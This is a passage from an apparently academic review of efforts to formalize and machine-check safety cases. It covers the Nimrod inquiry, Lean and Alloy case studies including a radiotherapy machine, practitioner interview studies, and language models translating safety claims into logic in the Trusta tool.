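Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), lists 12 shortcomings of military safety cases in general. They include excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and outside consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. None of the 12 concerns conclusions that don't follow from their premises. The closest is that safety cases become self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that a system is safe instead of asking why it might not be. Haddon-Cave found similar complaints in Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told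 that inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The Nimrod inquiry examined one accident with hindsight, and nobody asked it to check the safety argument line by line, so it was more likely to find organizational failures than invalid steps in the argument. Its findings therefore can't show that the argument's logic was good. But the inquiry concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the loss, so the faults it found were serious enough to matter whether or not the logic was also flawed.

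Haddon-Cave, who has seen GSN drawings that were yards long, also warns that diagrams can give "a false comfort in complexity". He cites Tim Kelly, one of the developers of GSN, who describes diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log, when the truth is less straightforward. Checking a diagram's syntax would not reveal this problem.

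Rushby proposes mechanized help to deal with the size of safety cases. Haddon-Cave instead recommends shorter cases, written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and easy enough for them to understand and use.

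## Case studies in which safety arguments were formalized

Counting fallacies in finished documents gives some idea of what a checker might have caught. Several research groups have gone further by formalizing an argument, or part of one, and reporting what they found. None of the groups described here put a whole safety case into logic. One group found the most serious flaws, mainly in a machine's software, using tools that analyze code rather than arguments.

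### Proving one kind of step at a time

Viger, Salay, Selim and Chechik (2020) consider it unrealistic to formalize a whole assurance case because the result would be too complex to write and understand. They instead formalized a few common ways of dividing a claim and proved the conditions under which each one is deductive. An author can use these as templates to write new arguments and improve existing ones. The slides *Large Scale Assurance* (2023) cite their paper for the view that full formalization is not practical.

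Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, a talk by the same group at the University of Toronto, set out the definitions. A claim consists of a set X and a property P, and means that every member of X has the property:

∀x ∈ X, P(x)

A strategy replaces a claim C with subclaims C1 to Cn, and it is deductive if (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ ... ∧ Cn) ⇒ C.

There are two main families of strategy.

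- Property decomposition keeps the set and divides the property. For example, "every run of the task finishes within 400 milliseconds" might become "every run computes for at most 250" and "other tasks interrupt every run for at most 150". The author has to show that the smaller properties add up to the original one.
- Domain decomposition keeps the property and divides the set. Rushby's division of an aircraft component's safety by operating mode is of this kind. The author has to show that the parts cover the whole set.

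The covering condition is S ⊆ X1 ∪ ... ∪ Xn, where S is the original set and X1 to Xn are the parts. For Holloway's control system, S is {H1, H2, H3}. Claims about only H1 and H3 would fail the condition, because H2 is in neither part. An Assurance 2.0 diagram lacks this check when somebody deletes the branch for H2. Like Rushby's proof, the covering condition can't reveal a fourth hazard that nobody listed.

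The Toronto group then moved the framework into Lean, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step). Murphy and colleagues found the general theorems easy to formalize. The harder problem was that safety engineers don't write Lean, so the group extended its modeling tool, MMINT-A. Users pick properties from a catalogue of about 30 patterns, such as "P happens before Q", and the tool searches for a proof using lemmas that the researchers have already proved.

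One of those lemmas shows how much detail a prover requires. For a vending machine, the lemma is that if the machine never serves before payment, and payment happens at some point, then whenever the machine serves, payment came first. The second condition is necessary, though it looks redundant in English, because the formal version of "never serves before payment" doesn't cover runs in which nobody ever pays. A machine that gave away all its drinks would therefore satisfy it.

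In *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues tried the method on two safety case studies from the literature. In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) extended it to families of related software products and built part of an assurance case for a family of medical devices. A formal methods expert formalizes the templates and proves them valid, and safety engineers then fill them in. One proof can therefore serve many arguments, which is a good answer to the objection that translating arguments into formal language takes too much labor. But *PLACIDUS* describes both formal verification and manual review of arguments as costly without measuring either, so it isn't clear how many arguments would have to use a template before it saved more time than the expert spent on it.

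The *PLACIDUS* paper also states the covering condition backwards, as X1 ∪ ... ∪ Xn ⊆ S. This requires the parts to lie inside S but not to cover it, so {H1} and {H3} would count as a complete division of {H1, H2, H3}. Lean could not have proved the template valid from that condition, so the error is presumably only in the prose. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives the condition correctly. The error is harmless here, but most readers of a formalized safety case would rely on the prose, which a proof checker doesn't check.

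### A missing premise that software found

*Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (2016) provides the strongest evidence that a tool can find an omission. In it, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues studied the Clinical Neutron Therapy System, which treats tumors with a beam of neutrons at the University of Washington Medical Center. To their knowledge, theirs was the first machine-checked safety case for a real system.

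The case concerns a single property, that the beam must turn off during treatment if any physical setting, such as the angle of the couch, moves outside the prescription's tolerances, unless the operator has overridden the check. This depends on several components. Small computers read the sensors and report to the therapy control software over an Ethernet network. The software signals a controller to open a relay, and the controller's output cuts the power that keeps the beam on.

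An argument in Rushby's style might contain the rule "if the software sends a shut-off message whenever a setting is out of tolerance, and the controller opens the relay whenever it receives one, then the beam turns off." A prover would accept this rule because somebody had asserted it. Pernsteiner and colleagues didn't assert any such rule. They described the components' states and messages in Alloy, a modeling language, and had its analyzer look for a sequence of events in which every stated property of the components holds but the beam stays on. Their first model allowed a sequence of roughly this kind:

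1. The couch moves out of tolerance, and the operator has not overridden the check.
2. The software sees the reading and sends a shut-off message, as its stated property requires.
3. The network loses the message.
4. The controller receives nothing, so its stated property doesn't require it to do anything.
5. The beam stays on.

The argument had left out the premise that the network doesn't drop messages. The researchers didn't have to suspect the omission, because the analyzer produced the counterexample on its own. In a related paper by the same team, Ernst, Grossman and colleagues include among their requirements for a design tool that it produce such counterexamples and let users formalize only the critical parts of a system.

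This is a real but limited exception to the claim that tools can't find omissions. The analyzer could find the missing premise because the model treated sending a message and receiving it as separate events. If the researchers had modeled messages as arriving the moment they were sent, the analyzer would have found no counterexample. Like a model checker, it checks only the model and the property that somebody chose. The search was also limited to sequences of at most ten events, which the researchers say is enough to cover all known treatment scenarios.

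Somebody still had to justify the premise after it was added to the model. Each property of a component depends on a named piece of evidence, and the checker runs the relevant tool to see whether that evidence passes. For the network, the evidence was expert approval and a document review. The tool for expert evidence only confirms that a written statement exists, and the researchers leave human auditors to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

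They also ran the kind of automatic check for contradictory premises that Rushby had said large cases would need. A contradictory model would have had no runs, so they used the analyzer to produce normal runs as well as dangerous ones: the beam staying on with all settings in tolerance, staying on because of an override, and shutting off.

### What turned up in the radiotherapy machine

Most of the flaws that Pernsteiner and colleagues report were in the machine's software.

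- A library function was supposed to keep part of a list, including the item at the upper limit, but the installed version dropped that item. The control software worked only because of this bug. If the engineers had upgraded to a corrected library, the beam might have failed to turn off when a setting was out of tolerance. They didn't know this until the researchers' program verifier reported an error.
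- The software was supposed to treat 0° and 360° as the same gantry angle. Because of a mistake in the arithmetic, it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same, so a gantry at 200° would satisfy a prescription for 160°.
- The software contained 59 references to records that didn't exist in it. Three came from a misspelled name and would have kept certain error messages from the operator. Another three were harmless leftovers, and 53 pointed to records in a separate installation but lacked a label saying so.

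The engineers had already found the gantry error during the first production run. They told the researchers only that the bug involved the gantry angle, and the verifier then produced a specific example of it. This is the closest the study comes to a test with a known answer, although the researchers knew roughly where to look.

The safety argument had two errors of its own. One was the missing premise about the network, and the other was a reference to a relay that did not exist in the machine. The researchers noticed the second error when they had to enter the relay's number for a tool to check and couldn't find one.

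Checking the argument found one of these problems directly. A program verifier found the first two software flaws, and a simple program that looks for broken references found the third. Pernsteiner and colleagues argue that the safety case also helped, because it showed them which properties of each component mattered. That is plausible, since a tool that proves a narrow class of properties is much easier to build than a general one. But they had started with an informal diagram of how the components jointly satisfied the property, and a good diagram might have guided their work just as well.

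The reported effort is modest. The model and all the tools came to 2,700 lines of code, and a full check took less than an hour. Late in the project, the researchers added a check of the connection between the software and the controller in under a day. They don't report how many hours people spent on the project. They also had unusually good resources, including a 200-page requirements document, a 2,100-line formal specification of the control software, and engineers who helped them design the model and audited it. A team formalizing the Nimrod safety case would have had a harder time.

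### Proofs inside a document for people

Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, write that assurance cases are "intended primarily for human consumption" and that people have to validate formal models informally. Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, co-wrote the paper. Their tool, Isabelle/SACM, lets people put ordinary sentences and machine-checked theorems in the same document. Isabelle is a proof assistant like Lean, and SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard for storing assurance cases, intended to unify notations such as GSN and CAE.

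One case study was Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area by checking people's cards and fingerprints. It covered one of Tokeneer's six security requirements, which specifies when the system may unlock the door. A user needs a valid card and a matching fingerprint, or a card with a certificate from an earlier check. Otherwise, an administrator with the role of guard needs a valid card.

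The researchers modeled user entry as a machine that moves between states such as "waiting for a finger" and "waiting for the user to remove the card". They proved that each operation preserves certain facts, for example that the system never waits for a finger unless the card is valid. They then calculated the conditions under which an operation would unlock a locked door, and proved that those conditions include either a valid card and fingerprint or a valid certificate. Isabelle found both proofs automatically.

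In the assurance case, the claim that Tokeneer satisfies the requirement rests on three subclaims:

- somebody has validated the model;
- the formal requirement correctly expresses the English one;
- the model satisfies the formal requirement.

The proof is evidence for the last subclaim. Nemouchi and colleagues leave the other two undeveloped, which is reasonable in a demonstration but would be a large gap in a real case. Their proof covers entry by users, while the English requirement also covers guards. A reviewer would have to notice this difference when judging whether the formal requirement matches the English one.

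Isabelle doesn't prove that the three subclaims imply the main claim either. The researchers kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic so that it could include informal reasoning. Isabelle checks that every claim, theorem and document the author refers to exists, but it would accept a link to a real theorem that is irrelevant. It also reruns the affected checks after an edit, so if a developer changes the model and the proof no longer works, anyone who opens the case can see this. That should help the people who maintain a system over many years.

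The Toronto group's template for model checking has a similar structure. Its subclaims are that the model represents the system, that the formal specification captures the intended property, that the model checker found no violations, and that the checking procedure is sound. In their 2025 example, Murphy et al. support the claim about violations with the checker's result and the other three with expert opinion. In both examples, the automated work supports one subclaim, and most of what Rushby calls epistemic doubt concerns the others.

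Tokeneer itself shows that this doubt can be justified. Its original developers specified it formally, and independent assessors certified it at level 5 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Nemouchi and colleagues report that Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless made the software behave abnormally with tests outside the conditions its designers had anticipated.

Newer work with Isabelle has the same division of labor. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) examines an autonomous underwater vehicle with a safety component that monitors it and enforces safety limits. Isabelle proved automatically that this component can't deadlock, meaning that it always has a possible next step. A model checker couldn't do this directly because the model uses real numbers. The main danger is that the vehicle will collide with something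 on the seabed, which a component that never deadlocks can still fail to prevent.

*ACCESS* (2024), which also concerns an underwater vehicle, describes a structured assurance case as vital for explaining the evidence about autonomous software to non-specialists. This supports Nemouchi and colleagues' view of who an assurance case is for.

### Partners who wanted to skip the formal part

Haley and colleagues met resistance to formal proofs when they developed arguments that a system can meet its security requirements. As Graydon describes, they split each argument into an outer argument, which is a proof in symbolic logic, and inner arguments, which informally support its premises. These arguments help engineers work out requirements and are not full assurance cases, but the division is close to the one Rushby proposes.

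One example concerns access for members of a human resources department. The outer argument is an 11-line proof, and one of its premises is that anyone who supplies the department's credentials is a member of it. The inner argument supports this premise with the claim that honest and reliable administrators hand out the credentials in person. It also includes the objection that a member of the department might be dishonest. The steps of the proof are simple, and the questions a security engineer would want to discuss are all in the inner argument.

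Haley and colleagues report that some of their industrial partners saw no use in the outer arguments and wanted to go straight to the inner ones. Haley's group replies that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner arguments test. Graydon objects that this doesn't explain why the outer argument has to be formal. His objection seems right for a proof this short, since a careful paragraph could have listed the same assumptions. The partners' reaction is anecdotal, and Graydon's account doesn't give the number who shared it. But people like them would have to use the method, and they would get no benefit from a proof they skipped.

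In *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs* (2009), Basir, Denney and Fischer translated proofs into GSN diagrams so that engineers could read them. Their example was a proof about software in an attitude control system, which controls a vehicle's orientation. The raw proof had too many bookkeeping steps to convert directly, so they had to group or remove many of them. The diagram showed which assumptions the proof used, for example that a particular number stands for an angular velocity.

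Basir and colleagues write that errors in theorem provers are very rare, but that errors in the formal description of the subject matter are much more common and ordinary proof checking misses them. This is only a general remark, but it comes from people who work with automated proofs. Their ambitions also shrank. Graydon notes that in 2009 they hoped to produce a comprehensive safety case for the program, but by 2012 Denney and colleagues were generating only the parts about software and joining them to handwritten arguments.

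### Checking or careful writing?

Someone formalizing an argument has to decide exactly what every sentence means. That alone will expose some problems, as when Rushby noticed the disconnected branch in Holloway's example before running the prover. A careful rewrite in English might expose the same problems for less money, and managers and mechanics could still read the rewritten argument.

In an argument about an unmanned aircraft, Brunel and Cazin formalized the claim that the function for detecting and avoiding obstacles is correct. Graydon quotes the formal version, which in English means that whenever an obstacle is closer than the minimum distance, the distance stays above zero until it exceeds the minimum again. This permits the aircraft to miss an obstacle by a centimeter. A reader can see that from the English sentence without knowing any formal logic, but could not have seen it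 from the word "correct".

The next table groups the findings by how they were found. The last column is a judgment about what a careful rewrite would have achieved, because nobody tried one.

| Finding | How people found it | Would a careful English rewrite have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected branch in Holloway's example | Rushby noticed it while translating | Probably |
| Relay that didn't exist | Researchers looked for its number | Probably, if the author had to cite evidence for every claim |
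| Missing premise about the network | Alloy produced a counterexample | Perhaps, if somebody asked what happens when a message gets lost |
| Wrong gantry angles | Engineers ran the machine; a program verifier later found an example | Unlikely |
| Dependence on a library bug | A program verifier reported an error | Very unlikely |
| References to missing records | A program searched the code | Very unlikely |

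The last three rows are good evidence for automated analysis of code, which Graydon doesn't dispute. Engineers can run such tools and cite the results in an argument written in plain English. Finding the missing premise about the network is the best candidate for a benefit of checking the argument itself. But HAZOP teams routinely ask what happens if a signal is absent, so an informal review might have found it too. The argument for using the checker is that it goes through every sequence within its limits, while a tired reviewer may not think to ask about the network.

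### What a study without a control group can show

The table below compares the three examples for which the researchers describe the formal work in most detail.

| | Vending machine | Radiotherapy machine | Tokeneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalized part | The division of one claim about the order of events | The argument for one safety property | A model of user entry and part of one requirement out of six |
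| What the tool checked | Whether the subclaims imply the claim | Whether the property can fail within ten events, and whether the evidence passes | The proof, and whether everything the argument cites exists |
| Flaws reported | None | Several in the software, two in the argument | None |
| Effort reported | No figures | Lines of code and running time | No figures |
| Informal review for comparison | None | None | None |

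In all three case studies, the people who designed the method also tried it out, but this doesn't make their findings false. The library bug in the radiotherapy software was dangerous regardless of who found it, and the study's one success is enough to show that a small team can build a machine-checked argument about a real medical device.

The case study by Pernsteiner and colleagues isn't enough to show that the method is better than the alternatives. It brought new people, expert in finding software errors, to a machine that its own engineers had maintained for years, and they would probably have found something by any method. Nobody planted errors in the argument beforehand, so nobody knows how many the checker missed. The results might also depend on the tool's inventors taking part, and engineers who learned Alloy or Lean from a manual might do worse.

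Authors also choose what to show. The *ACCESS* case study covers only the activities "where the benefits of automation can be reflected", partly because the vehicle's details are complex and confidential. This selection is openly stated and sensible in a demonstration, but readers can't learn from the example how often automation brings no benefit. Researchers who formalize an argument and find nothing may also be less likely to publish, although some do publish, as the Tokeneer paper shows.

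A fairer test would give three groups of engineers the same argument, containing known flaws, and the same number of hours. The first group would review it as usual, the second would rewrite it in precise English and cite evidence for every premise, and the third would formalize it and run a checker. If the second group found more flaws than the first, that would show the value of careful writing. Only a further gain by the third group would be evidence for the formal notation and its checker. Graydon has proposed similar experiments.

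## Literature surveys, reader experiments and practitioner studies

Researchers can measure some of the benefits and drawbacks of formalization by watching people write, read and review arguments. In 2015, Graydon described five such experiments. Studies of people who work with assurance cases have mostly used interviews and questionnaires, which show what engineers rely on but not whether a formal notation would help them find more errors.

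### A survey of twenty proposals

For the 2015 survey of proposals to formalize arguments, Graydon searched four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar) for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". Springer Link alone returned 40,283 results for "formal security argument", so Graydon looked at only the first 60 results when a list was very long. Graydon narrowed the results to 72 papers by title and abstract, then read the full texts and kept the 20 that discussed, at least in passing, a formal way of recording how evidence supports a claim about safety, security or something similar.

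The proposals vary widely. In 1992, Forder described an early tool for editing safety arguments and suggested that formal statements would let it detect inconsistencies automatically. Tolchinsky and colleagues proposed an aid for medical decisions, such as whether to transplant a particular organ into a particular patient. Denney, Naylor and Pai wanted to tag the elements of a GSN argument so that engineers could view, for instance, only the hazards that are both unlikely and catastrophic. Such filtering would be useful even if nobody made logical errors, but they didn't show that tagging was worth the effort when engineers could use an ordinary text search.

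Six papers claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine justifies more confidence in its conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Other claims of benefit also had little support. Yu and colleagues wrote that formal and informal arguments together help domain experts, but Graydon could not assess the case study they cited because it was described in too little detail.

One researcher selected and summarized all the papers in the survey. It contains at least one error, since the count of six includes the paper by Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl, which is missing from the list of twenty. The search terms could also have missed papers that use only the terms "assurance cases" or "dependability cases". Graydon argues that the survey was meant to give a reasonably complete list of the kinds of proposal, not a statistic. That is fair, but one good experiment outside the twenty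 papers would overturn any broader conclusion that nobody had shown a benefit. The survey also predates Assurance 2.0, the radiotherapy study and the Toronto group's templates.

Concluding from these papers that formalization has no benefit would be arguing from ignorance. Graydon doesn't conclude this, and even expresses hope that the proposals will help. Preliminary work is necessary, but Graydon complains that it may mislead practitioners who are new to safety arguments if it isn't labelled as preliminary. Graydon exempts only Rushby from this complaint.

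### Five things to measure

Graydon proposed measuring five separate effects, because a direct measurement of whether formalization makes systems safer would be difficult and slow.

| Effect | Participants | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of formal fallacies | Two groups of volunteers | One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, the other for both kinds | Time taken, and formal fallacies missed |
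| Effort of formalization | Volunteers whose expertise in formal methods is taken into account | Translate an informal argument into the formal notation | Time taken, allowing for practice |
| Loss of readers | People with the backgrounds expected of an argument's readers | Read a formal or an informal version of the same argument | Reading speed and comprehension, by background and training |
| Correct use of patterns | Two groups of volunteers | One group fills in informal patterns and reviews the result, the other uses a tool that checks the entries | Defect rate and time taken |
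| Judgments about evidence | Volunteer assessors | Judge whether evidence is good enough for its purpose, with and without formalization | Time taken, and agreement between assessors |

The experiment on fallacies would show how often reviewers miss formal fallacies, but not how often real arguments contain them. The benefit of a perfect checker depends on both rates. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers missed 40% of formal fallacies but only one argument in 50 contained one, the checker would improve only eight arguments in 1,000. The experimenters would probably have to plant some fallacies, since a real argument might not contain any.

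This experiment could also test Rushby's hope that reviewers who don't have to check the logic will do better work on the premises. The experimenters would only need to also count the informal fallacies each group finds. If the group that looks only for informal fallacies finds more of them, formal checking could improve the part of the review that no automated checker can do. Graydon's plan mentions only the time saved, which reviewers might not spend on the evidence.

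The experiment on patterns has a well-chosen control group. The volunteers without the tool also review their own work, so the tool has to do better than a simple manual check. But whether patterns help at all is also in doubt. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveys about two decades of research on patterns for designing safe systems and arguing for their safety, and finds a lack of research on how patterns improve safety claims. A tool could therefore reduce the number of blanks filled in wrongly without making the resulting arguments any more convincing.

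Agreement between assessors is the weakest of the proposed outcomes, as Graydon partly acknowledges. Assessors who agree about whether some evidence is good enough may all be wrong, although wide disagreement does show that at least some of them are. Formalization might even increase agreement for a bad reason, for example if assessors trust an argument more after hearing that a computer has proved it. The experimenters could check some judgments against known answers by including evidence that is known to be inadequate, such as unit tests offered as proof of a worst-case execution time.

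Graydon thought that measurements from even one or two systems would be better than none. Five years later, *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) still described the evidence for the value of safety cases in general as poor. In 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reviewed five earlier empirical studies of how practitioners use assurance cases. All five used interviews or questionnaires, with 9 to 52 participants each. Such studies can't provide the error rates and reading times that Graydon asked for.

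Part of the difficulty is that companies seldom publish assurance cases, because they contain trade secrets and descriptions of remaining risks. Habli and colleagues add that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. These obstacles apply less to Graydon's experiments, which could use a published or invented argument and volunteers unconnected with the system.

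### Losing readers

Some advocates of formalization recognize that it may exclude readers who never studied symbolic logic. Brunel and Cazin put their argument about an unmanned aircraft into temporal logic, but Graydon quotes them as saying that the ultimate aim is to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in that logic.

A small loss of comprehension could outweigh the benefit of the errors a checker finds, because people may consult an argument for as long as the system is in use. Suppose a checker finds a serious gap that reviewers would have missed in two arguments out of 100. Suppose also that operators consult each argument ten times before changing a procedure, and that they overlook an important assumption 5% of the time in the informal version and 6% of the time in the formal one. Across 100 arguments, formalization would then find two gaps but lead to ten more oversights.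 These numbers are invented, and an oversight may do less harm than a gap in the original argument. Still, a study of formalization that measures only the errors found by the checker could reach the wrong answer.

Keeping an informal version for ordinary readers might avoid this problem. Graydon notes that Rushby's proposal doesn't make clear whether the formal argument would replace the informal one or exist alongside it. With two versions, developers would have to update both whenever the system changes. If they update only one, the proof will be about a different argument from the one the operators read.

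Diagrams may also exclude some readers. Holloway proposed his text-based notations for people who find words easier to use than graphics. A reading experiment should compare symbols with both a diagram and prose, because the symbolic version might look better against a GSN diagram alone than it would against well-written prose.

### What practitioners rely on

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They had invited 29 people, mostly from their own professional networks. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases in the car industry. Two analysts separately labeled the topics in each passage of the transcripts, then met to discuss their differences. On average, they agreed on 57% of the detailed labels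 before these discussions and 97% after.

| Way of assessing or gaining confidence | Participants who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Considering who had worked on the case | 5 |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 or fewer |
| Bayesian belief networks | 2 or fewer |

All the participants had used review, but only five described checking whether the premises of each step support its conclusion. They usually contrasted this with less focused reviews that check spelling, style or notation. If most reviews are of the less focused kind, a missing premise could easily go unnoticed, which gives some support to Rushby's worry about human reviewers. Five may be an undercount, though, because the interviewer asked open questions and participants may have mentioned only what came to mind.

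One participant said that asking people to look at every decomposition in a GSN safety case can become quite labor-intensive. This favors automation if the software reduces the work, but a proof checker can examine the steps only after someone has translated them, which also requires looking at every decomposition.

In the most striking report of errors found, one participant's organization had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it searched systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt those safety cases. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, around 12 of them hard to fix. The organization was not compared with a team that spent the same time on another ordinary review, so some of the benefit may have come from looking again. Still, the people who had missed these problems knew the product well and had argued for its safety before. They could look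 for defeaters without symbolic logic or a theorem prover.

The study may overstate how widely engineers use defeaters. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and one researcher, Simon Diemert, had previously co-written a paper on a practitioner's experience with defeaters. The researchers acknowledge that a small sample chosen this way can't represent all practitioners.

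Participants were much less favorable toward calculating confidence as a number. Thirteen had a negative opinion of it, and only one had a clearly positive opinion. Two had used such a method on a real system. One participant objected that people don't know whether the methods work, and another expected a regulator to ask how the developers had proved a figure such as 86%. Some thought a baseless number was worse than no number, because people who don't understand the method might trust it.

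Another objection was the amount of work. One method based on Dempster-Shafer theory needs four numbers for each element at the bottom of the argument and three for each element above. An industrial case can have about 500 elements, so somebody would have to choose 1,500 to 2,000 numbers, each open to challenge.

The interviewer didn't ask about symbolic logic or proof checking, so the study doesn't show what these practitioners think of either. Some of their objections to numbers would probably apply to proofs too, since proofs also take extra work and developers would have to explain them to regulators who may not know the theory. The complaint that nobody knows what the result means applies less to a proof, although outsiders might still take "proved" to mean that the system is safe.

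Fourteen participants had used confidence assessments to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system. A method that made assessments more rigorous but harder to explain would therefore help with deployment decisions at the expense of communication, which is the more common use.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine experts, who valued assurance cases as an easily understood way to communicate and organize their thinking about safety. The experts rated the size of the cases and the difficulty of managing changes as the most significant problems, and the lack of suitable tools made both worse. These problems are a better reason to make arguments machine-readable than logical errors are. If an engineer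 changes a test, for example, software that stores the links between elements can list every claim that depends on that test. The software does not need to represent the content of the claims in symbols or check whether any inference is valid.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, practitioners also complained that the method was "too flexible". A stricter notation might help, but clearer guidance might do so with less effort. Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that changes to the process of writing safety cases will improve them more than new notations and tools. He wants to address confirmation bias, assurance work done after the fact, and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. A proof checker would have little effect on any of these. His view is a judgment about priorities, though, and needs testing as much as the claims for formalization do.

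### Claims specific enough to test

Interviews can identify problems but can't show which method solves them. Graydon (2020) therefore proposed more testable hypotheses about the value of safety cases in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*. A review by Rinehart and colleagues had already collected seven broad claims, such as that assurance cases organize information more effectively than conventional methods. According to Habli and colleagues, Graydon's hypotheses state that a given kind of argument provides more or better value of a given kind, to a given person, than an alternative does. A hypothesis about formalization might be that symbolic arguments help safety assessors judge evidence more reliably than GSN diagrams do.

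Habli and colleagues find such hypotheses interesting but think there are too many small ones that don't clearly fit together. They also object that the template omits the type of system and the setting in which people develop it. The same notation might be useful for one system and a waste of time for another.

Habli and colleagues give the example of software that controls the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner and software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. They suggest that a more rigorous and clearer argument might make very little difference for the brakes but reduce safety incidents for the taxiing system. However, they also hypothesize that too much rigor, for example from mathematical notation and automation, might be counterproductive even for the taxiing system, because it could make communication harder and hide sources of uncertainty that are difficult to formalize.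 They present these ideas as hypotheses to test, and suggest counting software-related safety incidents over five years of operation.

They also want researchers to explain how a method is supposed to work, so that others can test the intermediate steps without waiting years for accident figures. For formal checking, an advocate's explanation might go like this:

1. Someone translates the argument, and the checker reports a gap.
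2. The developers find new evidence or change the system, instead of adding a convenient axiom.
3. Reviewers spend the time they save on the hazards and the evidence.
4. They stop an unsafe system that they would otherwise have approved.

The radiotherapy study showed that the first step can happen. The developers' response in the second step is at least as important. Researchers could test it by giving engineers a failed proof and a deadline, and recording how they repair the argument.

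A critic could explain the overall effect differently, arguing that the translation takes time engineers would have spent on the hazard analysis, that fewer operators and managers read the result, and that somebody later changes a procedure without noticing that the argument depends on it. Both explanations could be partly right, and Habli and colleagues recommend designing studies to compare such rival explanations. They would prefer controlled experiments but consider case studies more practical, especially ones in which researchers observe a method in its normal industrial setting.

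Observation might also show that some of the manual work is useful in itself. Habli and colleagues suggest that writing safety cases may help engineers understand their system better, although researchers often treat this manual work as a weakness. Translating an argument into logic by hand could also help, since Rushby found the disconnected branch in Holloway's example that way. Automatic translation would reduce the work of formalization, but engineers might lose the benefit of working out what each claim means.

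## Language models as translators and reviewers of safety arguments

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate an English sentence into a logical formula in seconds, and a formula back into English. If they do this well, two of the critics' objections become much weaker, because translating an argument would take less labor, and managers and mechanics could read the result without learning symbolic logic. Language models can also review an argument written in plain English, so they could be an alternative to proof checkers as well as an aid to them.

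Much depends on whether the translation is faithful, that is, whether the formula means the same thing as the sentence. A proof checker can't test this because it receives only the formula.

### One sentence's path through Trusta

Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, described what they believed was the first tool to combine language models with automatic reasoning about assurance cases. Their main example is an automated trolley that carries goods around a warehouse and has to stop before it hits anything. Chen, Deng and Du later revised *Trusta* and showed more of the checking. A claim about the trolley's speed goes through the tool roughly like this:

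1. An engineer enters "The maximum running speed of the trolley is 1 m/s."
2. The tool sends the sentence to a language model with instructions, a list of permitted symbols and some worked examples. The model returns `trolley_speed <= 1` and explains which words produced which symbols.
3. The engineer renames the variable `rate`, so that it matches the other formulas in the argument.
4. Z3, an SMT solver, looks for values that satisfy all the supporting formulas but make the claim above them false. That claim is that the trolley can brake to a standstill before it reaches the obstacle.
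5. Z3 finds such values. The trolley's speed is −2 m/s, its braking distance is 8 meters, and the obstacle is 3 meters away.
6. The tool marks the claim in yellow and displays the numbers. The engineer works out that the formulas lack the condition `rate > 0` and adds it, and the tool reports "No Error".

The counterexample showed that the formulas allowed a trolley speed of −2 m/s. This was hardly a gap in the argument, because anyone who reads that the top speed is 1 m/s would take that to rule it out. The exercise was more useful in drawing attention to the need for a minimum deceleration, without which the trolley might not stop in time.

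GPT-4 made a more serious omission when Chen and colleagues asked it to break down the top claim. It produced 23 subclaims and 13 suggestions for evidence in under two minutes, but none of them dealt with the goods, which can slide off if the trolley brakes too hard. A person noticed this and added a branch about the hazard. Chen and colleagues explain that the top claim hadn't mentioned the goods, but engineers most need help with hazards that nobody has mentioned.

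### A valid proof of the wrong sentence

Suppose an engineer writes "On a dry floor, the trolley stops within 2 meters", and the model returns `stopping_distance <= 2`. The solver can then prove that the trolley stops before reaching an obstacle 3 meters away. The proof is valid, but it also covers wet floors, for which there is no evidence.

A failed proof will never reveal that a condition was dropped from a premise. Dropping a condition makes the premise stronger, and anything that followed from the weaker premise still follows from the stronger one. The solver may then also prove conclusions that the original premise didn't support.

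GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in the revised *Trusta*. It translated "The maximum acceleration of the trolley is 0.5 m/s²" as `trolley_accel == 0.5`, which fixes the acceleration at 0.5. The argument uses the same quantity for braking, so the formula implies that the trolley always brakes as hard as it can. From 1 m/s, it would then stop in 1 meter, but at the example's minimum deceleration of 0.18 m/s², it needs about 2.8 meters. If the obstacle were 2 meters away, the solver would accept the argument even though the trolley could hit the obstacle.

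Chen and colleagues rely partly on the solver to catch false output from the language model. The solver can detect a formula that contradicts the others, but it missed this error because 0.5 is compatible with a minimum of 0.18. A person corrected the formula. In the 2023 version, GPT-3.5 had translated the same sentence correctly, so one correct translation does not guarantee that later ones will be correct.

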